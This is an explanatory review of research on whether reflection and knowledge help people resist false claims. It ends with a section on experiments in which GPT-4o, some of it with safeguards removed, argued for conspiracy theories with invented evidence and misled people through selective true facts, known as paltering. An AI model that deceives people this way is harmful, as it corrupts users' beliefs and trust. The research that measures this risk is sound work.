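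## What does knowledge add that reasoning ability cannot?

Someone who stops to think about a claim needs knowledge to compare it with. A reader who knows that antibiotics work only against bacteria can quickly reject the claim that they kill viruses, but one who doesn't could think about it for an hour without finding anything wrong.

Reasoning alone can expose bad arithmetic or a contradiction, but most false news contradicts facts about the world rather than itself. Analytic thinkers may therefore tell true news from false better partly because they are more likely to consult what they know. This would fit Pennycook and Rand's finding that people with high CRT scores were more sensitive to how plausible a headline was, since plausibility depends on what the reader already believes.

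### Two careful readers and one argument

Suppose two equally careful readers read a well-made argument for a false claim. Both think they would be four times as likely to see an argument this good if the claim were true as if it were false. The first reader knows the subject and starts out 5% sure of the claim, or odds of 1:19. The argument multiplies those odds by four, to 4:19, or 17%. The second reader knows nothing about the subject and starts at 50%, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. She now believes the false claim, although she reasoned as well as the first reader.

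If more arguments of the same strength follow, and each contains new evidence, the two readers end up as follows:

| Arguments read | Reader who starts at 5% | Reader who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 46% | 94% |
| 3 | 77% | 98% |

So knowledge gives the first reader some protection, but three good arguments can overcome it. It protects her only because her belief is correct. If the claim were true and she were misinformed, then by the same calculation she would stay wrong for longer.

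Knowledge can also help by changing how strong an argument seems. A reader who knows the subject may notice that the argument leaves out the largest study, or that its key figure is ten years old. If she decides that someone could make an equally good argument for a false claim, this one should not change her confidence in its conclusion at all. A reader who doesn't know the subject can't make that correction, however carefully she reads, because she can't see from the text what is missing.

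### Science knowledge and the CRT

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* measured knowledge and analytic thinking in the same people. In March 2020, 853 Americans answered six CRT problems and 17 questions about basic science, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. Some then judged the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19, and the rest said whether they would share them. The table shows how accuracy judgments changed with each score, in standard deviations. The last column is the second minus the first.

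| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT score | −0.148 | 0.008 | 0.156 |
| Science knowledge | −0.080 | 0.079 | 0.159 |

Reasoning and science knowledge scores predicted about equally well how accurately people told true headlines from false ones, but only people who knew more science believed more of the true headlines. This may be because careful readers can often recognize a far-fetched story without knowing much about its subject, but to accept a surprising true story, they need some knowledge of why it could be true.

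These effects are small. The largest, −0.148, is roughly seven percentage points for each standard deviation in CRT score. Adjusting for age, gender, education and ethnicity made little difference, but the researchers did not adjust the effect of either test for scores on the other. People who do well on one test may also do well on the other, so the two effects can't simply be added. The science quiz also resembles the headline task, since it includes statements such as "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria", and some people may just be good at judging short statements.

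The headlines in that study came from a list that researchers had compiled. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, which is closer to what a platform faces. The researchers asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles each, and compared the ratings with those of three professional fact-checkers who had researched every article. People with higher CRT scores agreed more with the fact-checkers, and so did people who knew more about politics.

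Neither result shows that analytic thinkers do well *because* they consult their knowledge. If they do, CRT scores should matter most among people who know a lot and little among people who know nothing relevant. A researcher could test this by teaching half the participants some facts about an unfamiliar subject, then giving each participant either a few seconds or a few minutes to judge claims about it. The extra time should be much more helpful to participants who learned the facts than to those who didn't. Experiments on repeated claims come closest to such a test.

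### Believing what you know to be false

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. At that size, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a comparable new one about 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if repetition had no effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth.

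Psychologists long assumed that repeating a false statement makes it seem truer only to people who don't know the answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this assumption with statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and checked afterwards which facts each participant knew. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who knew the correct answer. Fazio and colleagues call this failure to use one's knowledge "knowledge neglect".

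They compared two models of how it happens. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and find the relevant fact with probability K. If they find nothing, they answer "true" because of fluency with probability F, and otherwise guess "true" with probability G. In the fluency-first model, fluency leads people to answer "true" with probability F before they have searched their memory at all. The chance that someone calls a false statement true is then

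knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of knowing that the Pacific is the largest ocean (K = 0.9) and, when she has to guess, is equally likely to accept or reject a claim (G = 0.5). She hears that the Atlantic is the largest often enough to raise her chance of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.3. Her chance of accepting the false claim then rises from 5.5% to 6.5% in the knowledge-first model, and from 14.5% to 33.5% in the fluency-first model.

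The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better than the knowledge-first model did, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes their conclusion. It revises the knowledge-first model, partly to allow for the possibility that people find it harder to refute a false statement than to confirm a true one. The revised model fitted seven earlier datasets about as well as the fluency-first model did.

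In the first of two new experiments, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, and later judged whether those statements and 60 new ones were true. Repetition increased belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for false ones that almost anyone would find implausible. In the second, 126 students read a hint before each statement. For example, they read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't before judging whether a helicopter is "an airplane without an engine". Relevant hints made them much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not measurably reduce the effect of repetition.

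The knowledge-first model fitted both experiments better than its rival, but it did not fit the second one well, so it is uncertain which process comes first. Even strong knowledge did not protect people completely, because repetition had some effect on implausible falsehoods in the first experiment. Reasoning ability doesn't seem to protect them either. Ye and colleagues cite research that found the repetition effect in people of differing cognitive ability, and the second experiment left out the CRT because it had provided no useful information in the first.

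The effect extends beyond trivia. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found it among people who accept climate science.

Judging a claim's accuracy when one first sees it helps more. In most experiments, people first do something else with the statements, such as rate how interesting they are. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found that repetition increased belief in news headlines less if people had rated their accuracy the first time. But Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that checking false statements at first sight removed the later effect of repetition only when people had relevant knowledge. This is what one would expect if reflection works by making people consult what they know.

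### Overestimating what you know

People are also poor judges of how much they know. Kwek and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and Rand in which people who overclaim, or say they know more than they do, were more likely to believe disinformation. Real knowledge can encourage overclaiming. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how familiar they were with financial terms, some of them made up. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance were more likely to claim that they knew the made-up terms.

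Repetition can add to the problem. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) tested whether seeing a trivia statement again makes people think they knew it before the study, using four experiments with a total of 773 people. If it does, someone who has met a false claim several times may count it as knowledge and use it to judge other claims.

Overconfidence also makes people too slow to accept good arguments. Suppose an expert gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, but 30% of the claims she rates this way turn out to be true. An argument that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should raise her estimate to 63%. If she starts from 5%, she will reach only 17%. This would protect her from a false argument, but it would also make her reject many true ones, like the listeners who distrust every persuader. People's sense of their own expertise is therefore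 a doubtful guide to how well they will judge an argument, whether it comes from a person or an AI system.

### Why age might help more than education

If knowledge matters, older and better-educated people should be better at telling true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues pooled 31 experiments and found that older people were better at this, with a difference in d' of 0.38 (95% credible interval 0.29 to 0.47). For formal education, the difference was only 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13), which they do not count as a credible effect.

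The figure for age compares people one standard deviation below and above the average, who would be about 26 and 57 years old. Older people were also more inclined to answer "false". Putting both estimates into the formulas for d' and c gives these approximate percentages for a typical headline:

| | Aged 26 | Aged 57 |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines called true | 71% | 71% |
| False headlines called true | 33% | 21% |

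Sultan and colleagues suggest that older people may have more knowledge or a larger vocabulary, follow the news more closely, or have better habits for judging sources. Brashier (2018) also argues that older adults' knowledge may protect them, but adds that they pay too much attention to positive information, which could leave them open to emotional appeals.

The table gives some reason to doubt that knowledge fully explains older people's advantage in judging headlines. In the COVID-19 study, people who knew more science believed more true headlines and fewer false ones. Older people believed fewer false headlines but not more true ones, so part of their advantage may come from caution. The older people who take part in online experiments may also be unusually comfortable with the internet. Despite this advantage, earlier studies have found that older adults share more misinformation than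 younger adults.

The 0.07 for education covers only what education adds beyond analytic thinking, because Sultan and colleagues' model holds CRT scores constant. If studying makes people more analytic, and this makes them better judges of headlines, the improvement is counted under analytic thinking. The measure of education was also crude, with three levels (secondary, undergraduate and graduate). Four of the 31 studies had no data on education, so Sultan and colleagues filled in the average.

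Even so, an interval that ends at 0.13 makes a large separate benefit unlikely. A degree may not teach the facts people need to judge headlines. Four years of studying chemistry, for example, gives someone little help with a headline about a senator. More educated people were also slightly more inclined to call headlines true (0.10). Sultan and colleagues cite other research in which highly educated people fell for objective-sounding language and official-looking websites.

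### Knowing whom to trust

Hardly anyone has checked that antibiotics don't kill viruses. People know it because a doctor or a textbook told them, and the doctor learned it from someone else. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that nearly all knowledge about subjects such as medicine and climate depends on other people in this way, including most of what scientists know. Relying on others is rational because what informed people believe is evidence about what is true. Like those who accept climate science, people who reject it often believe the sources they consider reliable. They go wrong because those sources are bad. Levy concludes that improving the sources around people will do more good than urging them to think for themselves.

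A simple calculation shows why thinking harder may add so little. Suppose a layperson's own reasoning about technical claims is right 60% of the time and a good expert is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree about a claim that is as likely to be true as false, the chance that the expert is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86%

If learning to reason better raises a layperson's accuracy from 60% to 70%, they should still defer to an expert who is right 79% of the time. But if the supposed expert is right only half the time, even the layperson who is right 60% of the time should ignore them. In this example, choosing the right expert matters much more than the ten-point gain from better reasoning.

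Experiments with headlines give Levy some support. People were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they could see which outlet each came from, and in Sultan and colleagues' analysis this helped Republicans more than Democrats (by 0.17 in d'). Allen and colleagues found only a small benefit from naming the publisher, but a large one from combining many people's judgments. The average rating from 12 laypeople who saw neither the publisher nor the full article correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating at 0.57, which was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' average correlation with one another (0.62). A reader could therefore do well without any expertise by adopting the crowd's verdict.

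The main reply to Levy is that people have to decide whom to trust, which also takes reasoning. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice faced with two experts who disagree. The novice can't assess the evidence directly but can ask whether one expert answers the other's objections, what other experts think, what credentials and track records the two have, and whether either has a stake in the answer. Some of these checks are easy to get wrong. For example, agreement among many experts means little if they all copied one of them, as when websites copy each other's stories. The average rating from Allen and colleagues' laypeople was informative partly because they gave their ratings separately.

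Levy could answer that people also rely on others to tell them which credentials are worth having and which track records are real. Someone who grew up among unreliable sources may apply all of Goldman's checks carefully and still choose the wrong expert. That seems right, but reflection can still help a reader who trusts several sources notice when they contradict each other or when one keeps making wrong predictions.

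These checks also depend on knowing where a claim comes from. Sultan and colleagues warn that AI makes it easier to exploit people's reliance on credible-looking sources. When an argument is unsigned, readers can't check the author's track record or credentials, so those who don't know the subject can judge the argument only by how good it seems.

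## When does careful thought about an argument favour the truth?

A headline only states a claim, while an argument also gives reasons to believe it. Whether thinking about those reasons brings people closer to the truth depends on what they notice and which side has the better argument.

### Two routes to persuasion

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of how people respond to arguments. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about an issue and the arguments on it, which is much the same as reflection. On the central route, people examine the arguments and change their minds if their thoughts about them are mostly favourable. On the peripheral route, people rely on surface cues, such as how much they like the speaker, whether the speaker seems to be an expert, or how many arguments there are.

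O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, explains that these routes are the two ends of a scale. The more people think, the more the arguments affect them and the less the cues do. People think more when they are motivated and able to. They are more motivated if the issue affects them or if they have a high need for cognition, and more able if they know the subject and are not distracted.

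### An advertisement for a razor

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, tested the model on 160 students at the University of Missouri. Each student read a booklet of 12 advertisements, including one for a disposable razor called Edge, which the researchers had invented. They varied three things:

- Involvement: half the students expected to choose a razor as a free gift and read that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was on trial only on the East Coast.
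- Arguments: the strong version mentioned a handle shaped to prevent slipping and tests in which Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version said that Edge floats, comes in various colours and "can only be used once but will be memorable".
- Endorsers: the advertisement showed either two famous athletes or two ordinary people from Bakersfield, California.

The students then rated the razor from −4 to +4. These are the averages:

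| | Low involvement | High involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments, ordinary people | −0.12 | −1.10 |
| Weak arguments, athletes | 1.21 | −1.36 |
| Strong arguments, ordinary people | 0.96 | 1.98 |
| Strong arguments, athletes | 1.85 | 1.80 |

Strong arguments raised the rating by about 3.1 points more than weak ones did among the involved students, and by about 0.9 among the others. The athletes raised it by about 1.1 points among the less involved students and made no clear difference among the involved ones. Involvement mattered most when the arguments were weak, where the involved students gave ratings 1.8 points lower than the others did. When the arguments were strong, their ratings were only 0.5 points higher. Analytic thinkers similarly differ from other people mainly in rejecting more false headlines.

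Whether something is a surface cue depends on the claim. In an earlier experiment with a shampoo advertisement, attractive endorsers impressed involved and uninvolved students equally. Petty and colleagues suspect this happened because the endorsers' hair was evidence about the shampoo.

### "Strong" means convincing

Edge did not exist, so nobody had compared it with other razors, and the strong arguments were false. Yet the students with the most reason to think about those arguments found them more convincing than the other students did. They had no way to check the test results, so this was not foolish of them. The experiment shows that careful thought makes people respond more to how good an argument seems, but not that it makes them respond to whether the argument is true.

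Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong and weak arguments by testing them on people beforehand. An argument counts as strong if people who think carefully about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and as weak if their thoughts are mostly unfavourable. O'Keefe objected that this makes part of the theory circular, and *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes his comparison: "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If an experiment found that careful readers were no more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments or failed to make people think, and they would keep the theory.

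The objection applies only to the findings about careful readers. Petty and colleagues also found that strong arguments lose most of their advantage among people who aren't thinking much, and that famous athletes have more influence on those people. Neither result follows from the definition of a strong argument. But anyone who claims that careful thought favours *good* arguments needs a standard of goodness that doesn't depend on whom the arguments persuade.

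### Do careful readers notice weak evidence?

*A Normative And Empirical Approach* applied such a standard to 18 arguments from Petty and Cacioppo's experiments. All were for requiring American students to pass an exam in their main subject to graduate. Two judges assessed each argument with a list of critical questions, such as whether an effect could have another explanation. The answers were unfavourable 25% of the time for the weak arguments and 3% for the strong ones. So the arguments that people had found convincing were also better by an independent standard.

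However, the strong and weak arguments differed in two ways. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguish how likely a proposal is to have some consequence from how desirable that consequence is. One weak argument was that the exam would make students more anxious, which is a poor reason to introduce an exam even if the evidence for it is excellent. When Areni and Lutz asked people to rate the arguments on both, the ratings differed in desirability but not in likelihood.

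The 2002 study therefore included an experiment with 60 Dutch students that kept the promised benefits the same and weakened only the evidence. Some students read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year, and others that a different university would do so in about ten years. The weakened versions had three flaws:

- Grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, but that university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
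- The source for the claim that the exam improved teaching was a teacher instead of the education ministry.
- The evidence that graduates earned more came from one hotel and catering school instead of two universities.

These flaws made no measurable difference to the students' attitudes, whether or not the exam would affect them. With only 15 students reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned the flaws, which is very few even allowing for the half of the students who read the better evidence and had less to notice.

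This is a problem for anyone relying on reflection to detect false claims. The desirability of a factual claim's consequences doesn't affect whether it is true, and judging whether it is true requires the kind of evidence that these students failed to question. *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences* (2014) also cites studies in which people were more sensitive to desirability than to likelihood. O'Keefe expected something like this. He thought it plausible that careful readers favour well-reasoned arguments but notice some kinds of flaw and miss others. For example, they tend to give a single vivid case more weight than it deserves, even when thinking hard.

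### How well has the model held up?

The model also predicts that people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, will distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found this in 1983, but Many Labs 3, a large replication project, did not. According to FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, the project's 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the difference was not reliably larger among those with a high need for cognition.

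Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had used an unsuitable procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then tried a revised procedure with 1,219 people at nine sites. This time the predicted effect appeared, but it was much smaller than the original studies had suggested. It accounted for at most 2.5% of the variation in how persuaded people were. The team also couldn't confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one in Many Labs 3.

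Another challenge comes from researchers who, like Neil Levy, treat the source of an argument as evidence instead of as a shortcut for people who aren't thinking. In *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, participants judged how strongly a fictional character would believe a claim. The quality of the argument and the reliability of its source each mattered about as much when the character was thinking hard as when the character wasn't. That contradicts the elaboration likelihood model, but the participants were predicting someone else's beliefs. They may have been thinking carefully in both conditions, or may not know how inattentive people behave.

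### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

The elaboration likelihood model is about listeners, but a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber also covers the people making the arguments. Their 2011 paper, *Why do humans reason?*, proposes that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, and only secondarily for improving one's own beliefs. People depend on what others tell them, which leaves them open to deception. Speakers therefore benefit from being able to give reasons, and listeners from being able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

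If that is right, people should reason differently as speakers and as listeners. A speaker who wants to win has no use for evidence against their own position, so people should mostly look for reasons that support what they already think. Listeners, who lose out if they accept a bad argument or reject a good one, should be more demanding and more accurate.

There is a lot of evidence for the first half. Mercier and Sperber explain many well-known failures of reasoning by proposing that people reason in order to make a case. Even when alone, people who expect to have to defend their opinions look for support for them, which can make false beliefs persist. They also prefer decisions that are easy to justify over better ones that aren't.

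*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) compares how people produce arguments with how they evaluate them. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other participants, one of which was secretly their own. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument from minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they weren't just being contrary. Mercier and Sperber also point out that groups often solve such problems better than their members do alone.

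One of the critics' objections to the theory is that even if reasoning evolved for arguing, people may since have put it to other uses, such as planning or working something out alone. The experiments with time pressure don't clearly support this objection. People in them judged headlines better after thinking on their own, but they were evaluating claims that someone else had made, which the theory expects people to do well.

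Evaluating an argument requires two skills: seeing whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and knowing whether the premises are true. Only the first matters in a logic problem, which contains everything needed to solve it, but an argument about vaccines or crime depends on facts outside the text. Someone who can spot a faulty solution to a puzzle may not be able to spot an invented statistic. The Dutch students evaluated other people's arguments about an exam that some of the students expected to take, and hardly any mentioned the flaws in the evidence.

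Listeners' loyalties may also affect how well they judge arguments. Kahan and colleagues think people examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. If so, people will be poor judges of arguments for their own side, whoever makes them. Mercier and Sperber's claim about evaluation is therefore most convincing when the listener has no stake in the answer and can check each step.

### A condition for reflection to help

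According to the two theories, speakers make the best case they can, whether or not they are right, and listeners who reflect respond more to the quality of that case and less to surface cues. Together, the theories suggest that reflection should help whichever side has a larger advantage in quality than in cues, so it should favour the truth when that side is right.

A simple formula makes this precise. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let Q be how good an argument seems under scrutiny, S the strength of its surface cues, and w the amount of reflection, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). Then

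apparent strength = w × Q + (1 − w) × S

Now suppose a listener hears one argument for a true claim and another for a false claim that contradicts it. Let ΔQ be the true argument's lead in quality and ΔS its lead in surface cues, with a negative number meaning that the false argument is ahead. The true argument's lead in apparent strength is

w × ΔQ + (1 − w) × ΔS = ΔS + w × (ΔQ − ΔS)

Raising w increases this lead only if ΔQ is greater than ΔS. If the two are equal, reflection makes no difference, and if ΔQ is smaller, reflection helps the falsehood.

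In the table, both arguments have the same surface cues (S = 2). The true argument has a quality of 3, and the quality of the false one varies. The table shows the true argument's lead with little reflection and with a lot.

| Quality of true and false arguments | Lead at w = 0.2 | Lead at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

When surface cues are equal, reflection increases the better arguer's advantage. The better arguer is telling the truth in the first row but not in the last, and the listener reflects equally well in both.

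Most of the false headlines in the experiments were far-fetched, like the false argument in the first row. This may be why reflection seems to help more reliably in research on headlines than it would against a skilled opponent.

Surface cues are rarely equal, and a large difference in them can keep the weaker argument ahead even when people reflect more. Suppose a dull scientist with the better evidence (Q = 3, S = 1) debates a charming fraud (Q = 2, S = 4). ΔQ is 1 and ΔS is −3, so the scientist's lead is −3 + 4w. Every increase in reflection helps her, but she is behind until w reaches 0.75. If an experiment made people think slightly harder but left w below 0.75, most of them would still believe the fraud.

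Now suppose the scientist has a good reputation and the fraud has none, so she leads by 2 on surface cues but still by only 1 on quality. Her overall lead, 2 − w, shrinks as listeners reflect more and w rises, even though her argument is better. They are relying less on her expertise, which is a reliable cue, and more on their own assessment of the evidence, which favours her less strongly. O'Keefe argues that relying on such cues can be perfectly rational, since nobody has time to examine every issue and experts usually know more.

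The formula assumes that listeners who pay more attention to quality pay less attention to cues. O'Keefe notes that under a rival theory, the heuristic-systematic model, the effects of quality and cues can add up. If cues keep their full weight no matter how much people think, the true argument's lead is ΔS + w × ΔQ, and reflection helps the truth whenever the true argument is even slightly better. This changes the result for the scientist with a good reputation, but not for any row of the table. Under both assumptions, reflection helps a falsehood if it has a better argument than the truth and equal surface cues.

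### What a reader can't see

Q is how good an argument seems to a particular listener, which may be very different from how good it is. Any careful reader can see whether the reasons are relevant and consistent, and whether they would be enough to support the conclusion if true. But readers who don't know the subject and don't look things up have to take the evidence on trust, as the students did with the tests of the Edge razor.

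People arguing for the truth still often have an advantage. They can use real evidence, which tends to fit together and to agree with what listeners already know. But they are limited to the evidence that exists, which may come from small studies with mixed results, while someone willing to invent a study can give it thousands of participants and a clear conclusion. Only experiments can show how large the truth's advantage is in practice, including when an AI system does the arguing.

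Suppose the false argument in the last row of the table gets its quality of 4 from a clinical trial that never took place. If a reader thinks harder about the text without checking it, w rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the false argument's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.8. If the reader instead looks for the trial and finds that it doesn't exist, they might lower the argument's quality to 1. The true argument then leads by 1.6 when w is 0.8.

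Suspicion can't replace checking the evidence, because it can make true and false arguments seem weaker by the same amount. Suppose a reader rates a true argument 3 for quality and a false one 4, and can't verify the evidence for either. If she takes two points off each, the scores drop to 1 and 2, and the false argument is still one point ahead.

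## Do AI systems persuade people of falsehoods as easily as of truths?

When people were unsure whether a claim was true, AI systems persuaded them of falsehoods about as easily as of truths. People who are confident of a correct answer are harder to mislead, which gives the truth a moderate advantage. Models also become worse at arguing for a falsehood when researchers tell them to use only accurate claims.

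### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 2,724 Americans, each of whom described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Popular choices included the Kennedy assassination and the origins of COVID-19. Participants counted as unsure if they rated their theory between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each then exchanged up to ten messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

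The first experiment used a model retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used ordinary GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third also used ordinary GPT-4o, but instructed it to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale.

| | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
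|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Accurate claims only (818 people) | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, and the small difference in each experiment was not distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's safeguards made hardly any difference, because ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily. One participant started out 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model without safeguards told them about supposed classified documents and laboratory tests, and they ended up 99% sure.

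These results have two weaknesses as a test of whether truth has an advantage. Some conspiracy theories are true, so the theories are a rough stand-in for false claims. There was also no control group that had a neutral conversation. If simply discussing a theory makes people two points more sceptical, the model's effects in the first experiment would be about +16 and −10 points, which are less similar than the measured effects.

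### Large shifts and good impressions

The averages for the first experiment don't show that large shifts towards disbelief were more common than large shifts towards belief. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards disbelief. Among those who heard the case for it, 8% moved that far towards belief, though smaller increases were common. Costello and colleagues think the model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and persuaded fewer people to abandon one almost completely. They suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot.

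Part of this difference could come from the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, so a typical person could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45. Anyone who started above 60 had no room to rise by 40 points, while only people who started below 40 had no room to fall that far.

Participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories higher in quality than the arguments against them, at 4.11 compared with 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also said the model gave more new information and was more collaborative when it argued for the theory. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among people the model had tried to mislead.

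These ratings give reason to doubt that people could resist such arguments by reading them more carefully. However, participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so arguments against those theories also went against their own views. Some of the difference in ratings may reflect how pleasant the conversation was.

### Misleading people with accurate statements

To check whether the instruction to be accurate worked, Costello and colleagues had another AI system look up the model's 95,705 factual claims online (about 40 per conversation) and score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, its claims averaged 77. When it was instructed to be accurate, they averaged 90, almost the same as the 91 for claims made in arguments against the theories.

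The instruction reduced the effect of arguing for a theory from 11.9 points to 4.8, for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. It often started to, but ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory but was less persuasive than without the instruction. Belief in those conversations must have risen by about 8 points to produce the overall average of 4.8 (0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6).

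The paper describes this second change as a 67% reduction in effectiveness, but 8 points is about 67% *of* 11.9, so the reduction was probably closer to a third. In conversations on topics where the model would argue either side, the truth had an advantage of 3.2 points (p = 0.038).

An accurate model could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. For example, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that President Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. A model would be paltering if it mentioned this but left out that scientists later rejected the committee's main evidence.

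An AI model can mislead a reader by mentioning only the facts that favour a theory. Suppose there are eight relevant facts. Three are twice as likely if the theory is true, and five are twice as likely if it is false. A reader who starts at even odds and learns all eight should multiply those odds by 2³ × (1/2)⁵ = 1/4, and end up 20% sure of the theory. If the model mentions only the three favourable facts, and the reader assumes there are no others, the odds become 8:1 and the reader ends up 89% sure.

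This reader could confirm that all three facts are correct, but thinking harder about them wouldn't reveal the five that are missing. Fact-checkers have the same problem because there is no false statement to flag.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, may also explain some of the model's success when it was free to lie, because most of its claims were fairly accurate even then. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the model still raised belief in the theory it argued for by 13.4 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second.

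### Can a correction undo the damage?

After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them. A second AI conversation then corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points and ended about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points and ended about 3 points below that level.

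So people had not become attached to their new beliefs. But the conditions for a correction were unusually good, because it came immediately and the second AI had a transcript of everything the first had said. The false argument may also have still had some effect after the correction. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12 points below where they had started, about twice as far as those who heard the false argument and then the correction.

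### Questions with a right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided the uncertainty about which conspiracy theories are false by using questions with known answers. They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Many have a tempting wrong answer. One is a version of the lily-pad problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, with a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The four experiments worked like this:

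1. The participant answers all 30 questions and says how confident they are in each answer, from 0% to 100%.
2. The researchers choose five of the questions. The participant discusses each one for up to five minutes with an "advisor", who argues for an answer that the researchers have assigned.
3. The participant answers the question again. In some conditions, they then learn the correct answer.

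The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. In the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

This design makes it tricky to measure the truth advantage. If an advisor that has always been right persuades someone of another true answer, the reason could be either the argument or the advisor's record. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled only first conversations, when the advisor had no record, and final conversations in the experiments where it was equally likely to be arguing for a true or a false answer. The AI disagreed with the participant in 677 of these conversations. It persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong (p = 0.011).

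### Why confidence matters

The truth advantage depended on how confident people were to begin with. Jones and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the same 677 conversations, which gives these estimates of how often the AI changed people's answers:

| | 50% confident at first | 90% confident at first |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, AI argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |
| Started right, AI argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
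| Truth advantage | 1 point | 17 points |

Confidence helped people resist the AI when they were right, but it made much less difference when they were wrong. Perhaps many of those who were right knew why and could spot a flaw in the AI's argument. People who were confidently wrong may have been relying on a tempting first answer that a good explanation could correct.

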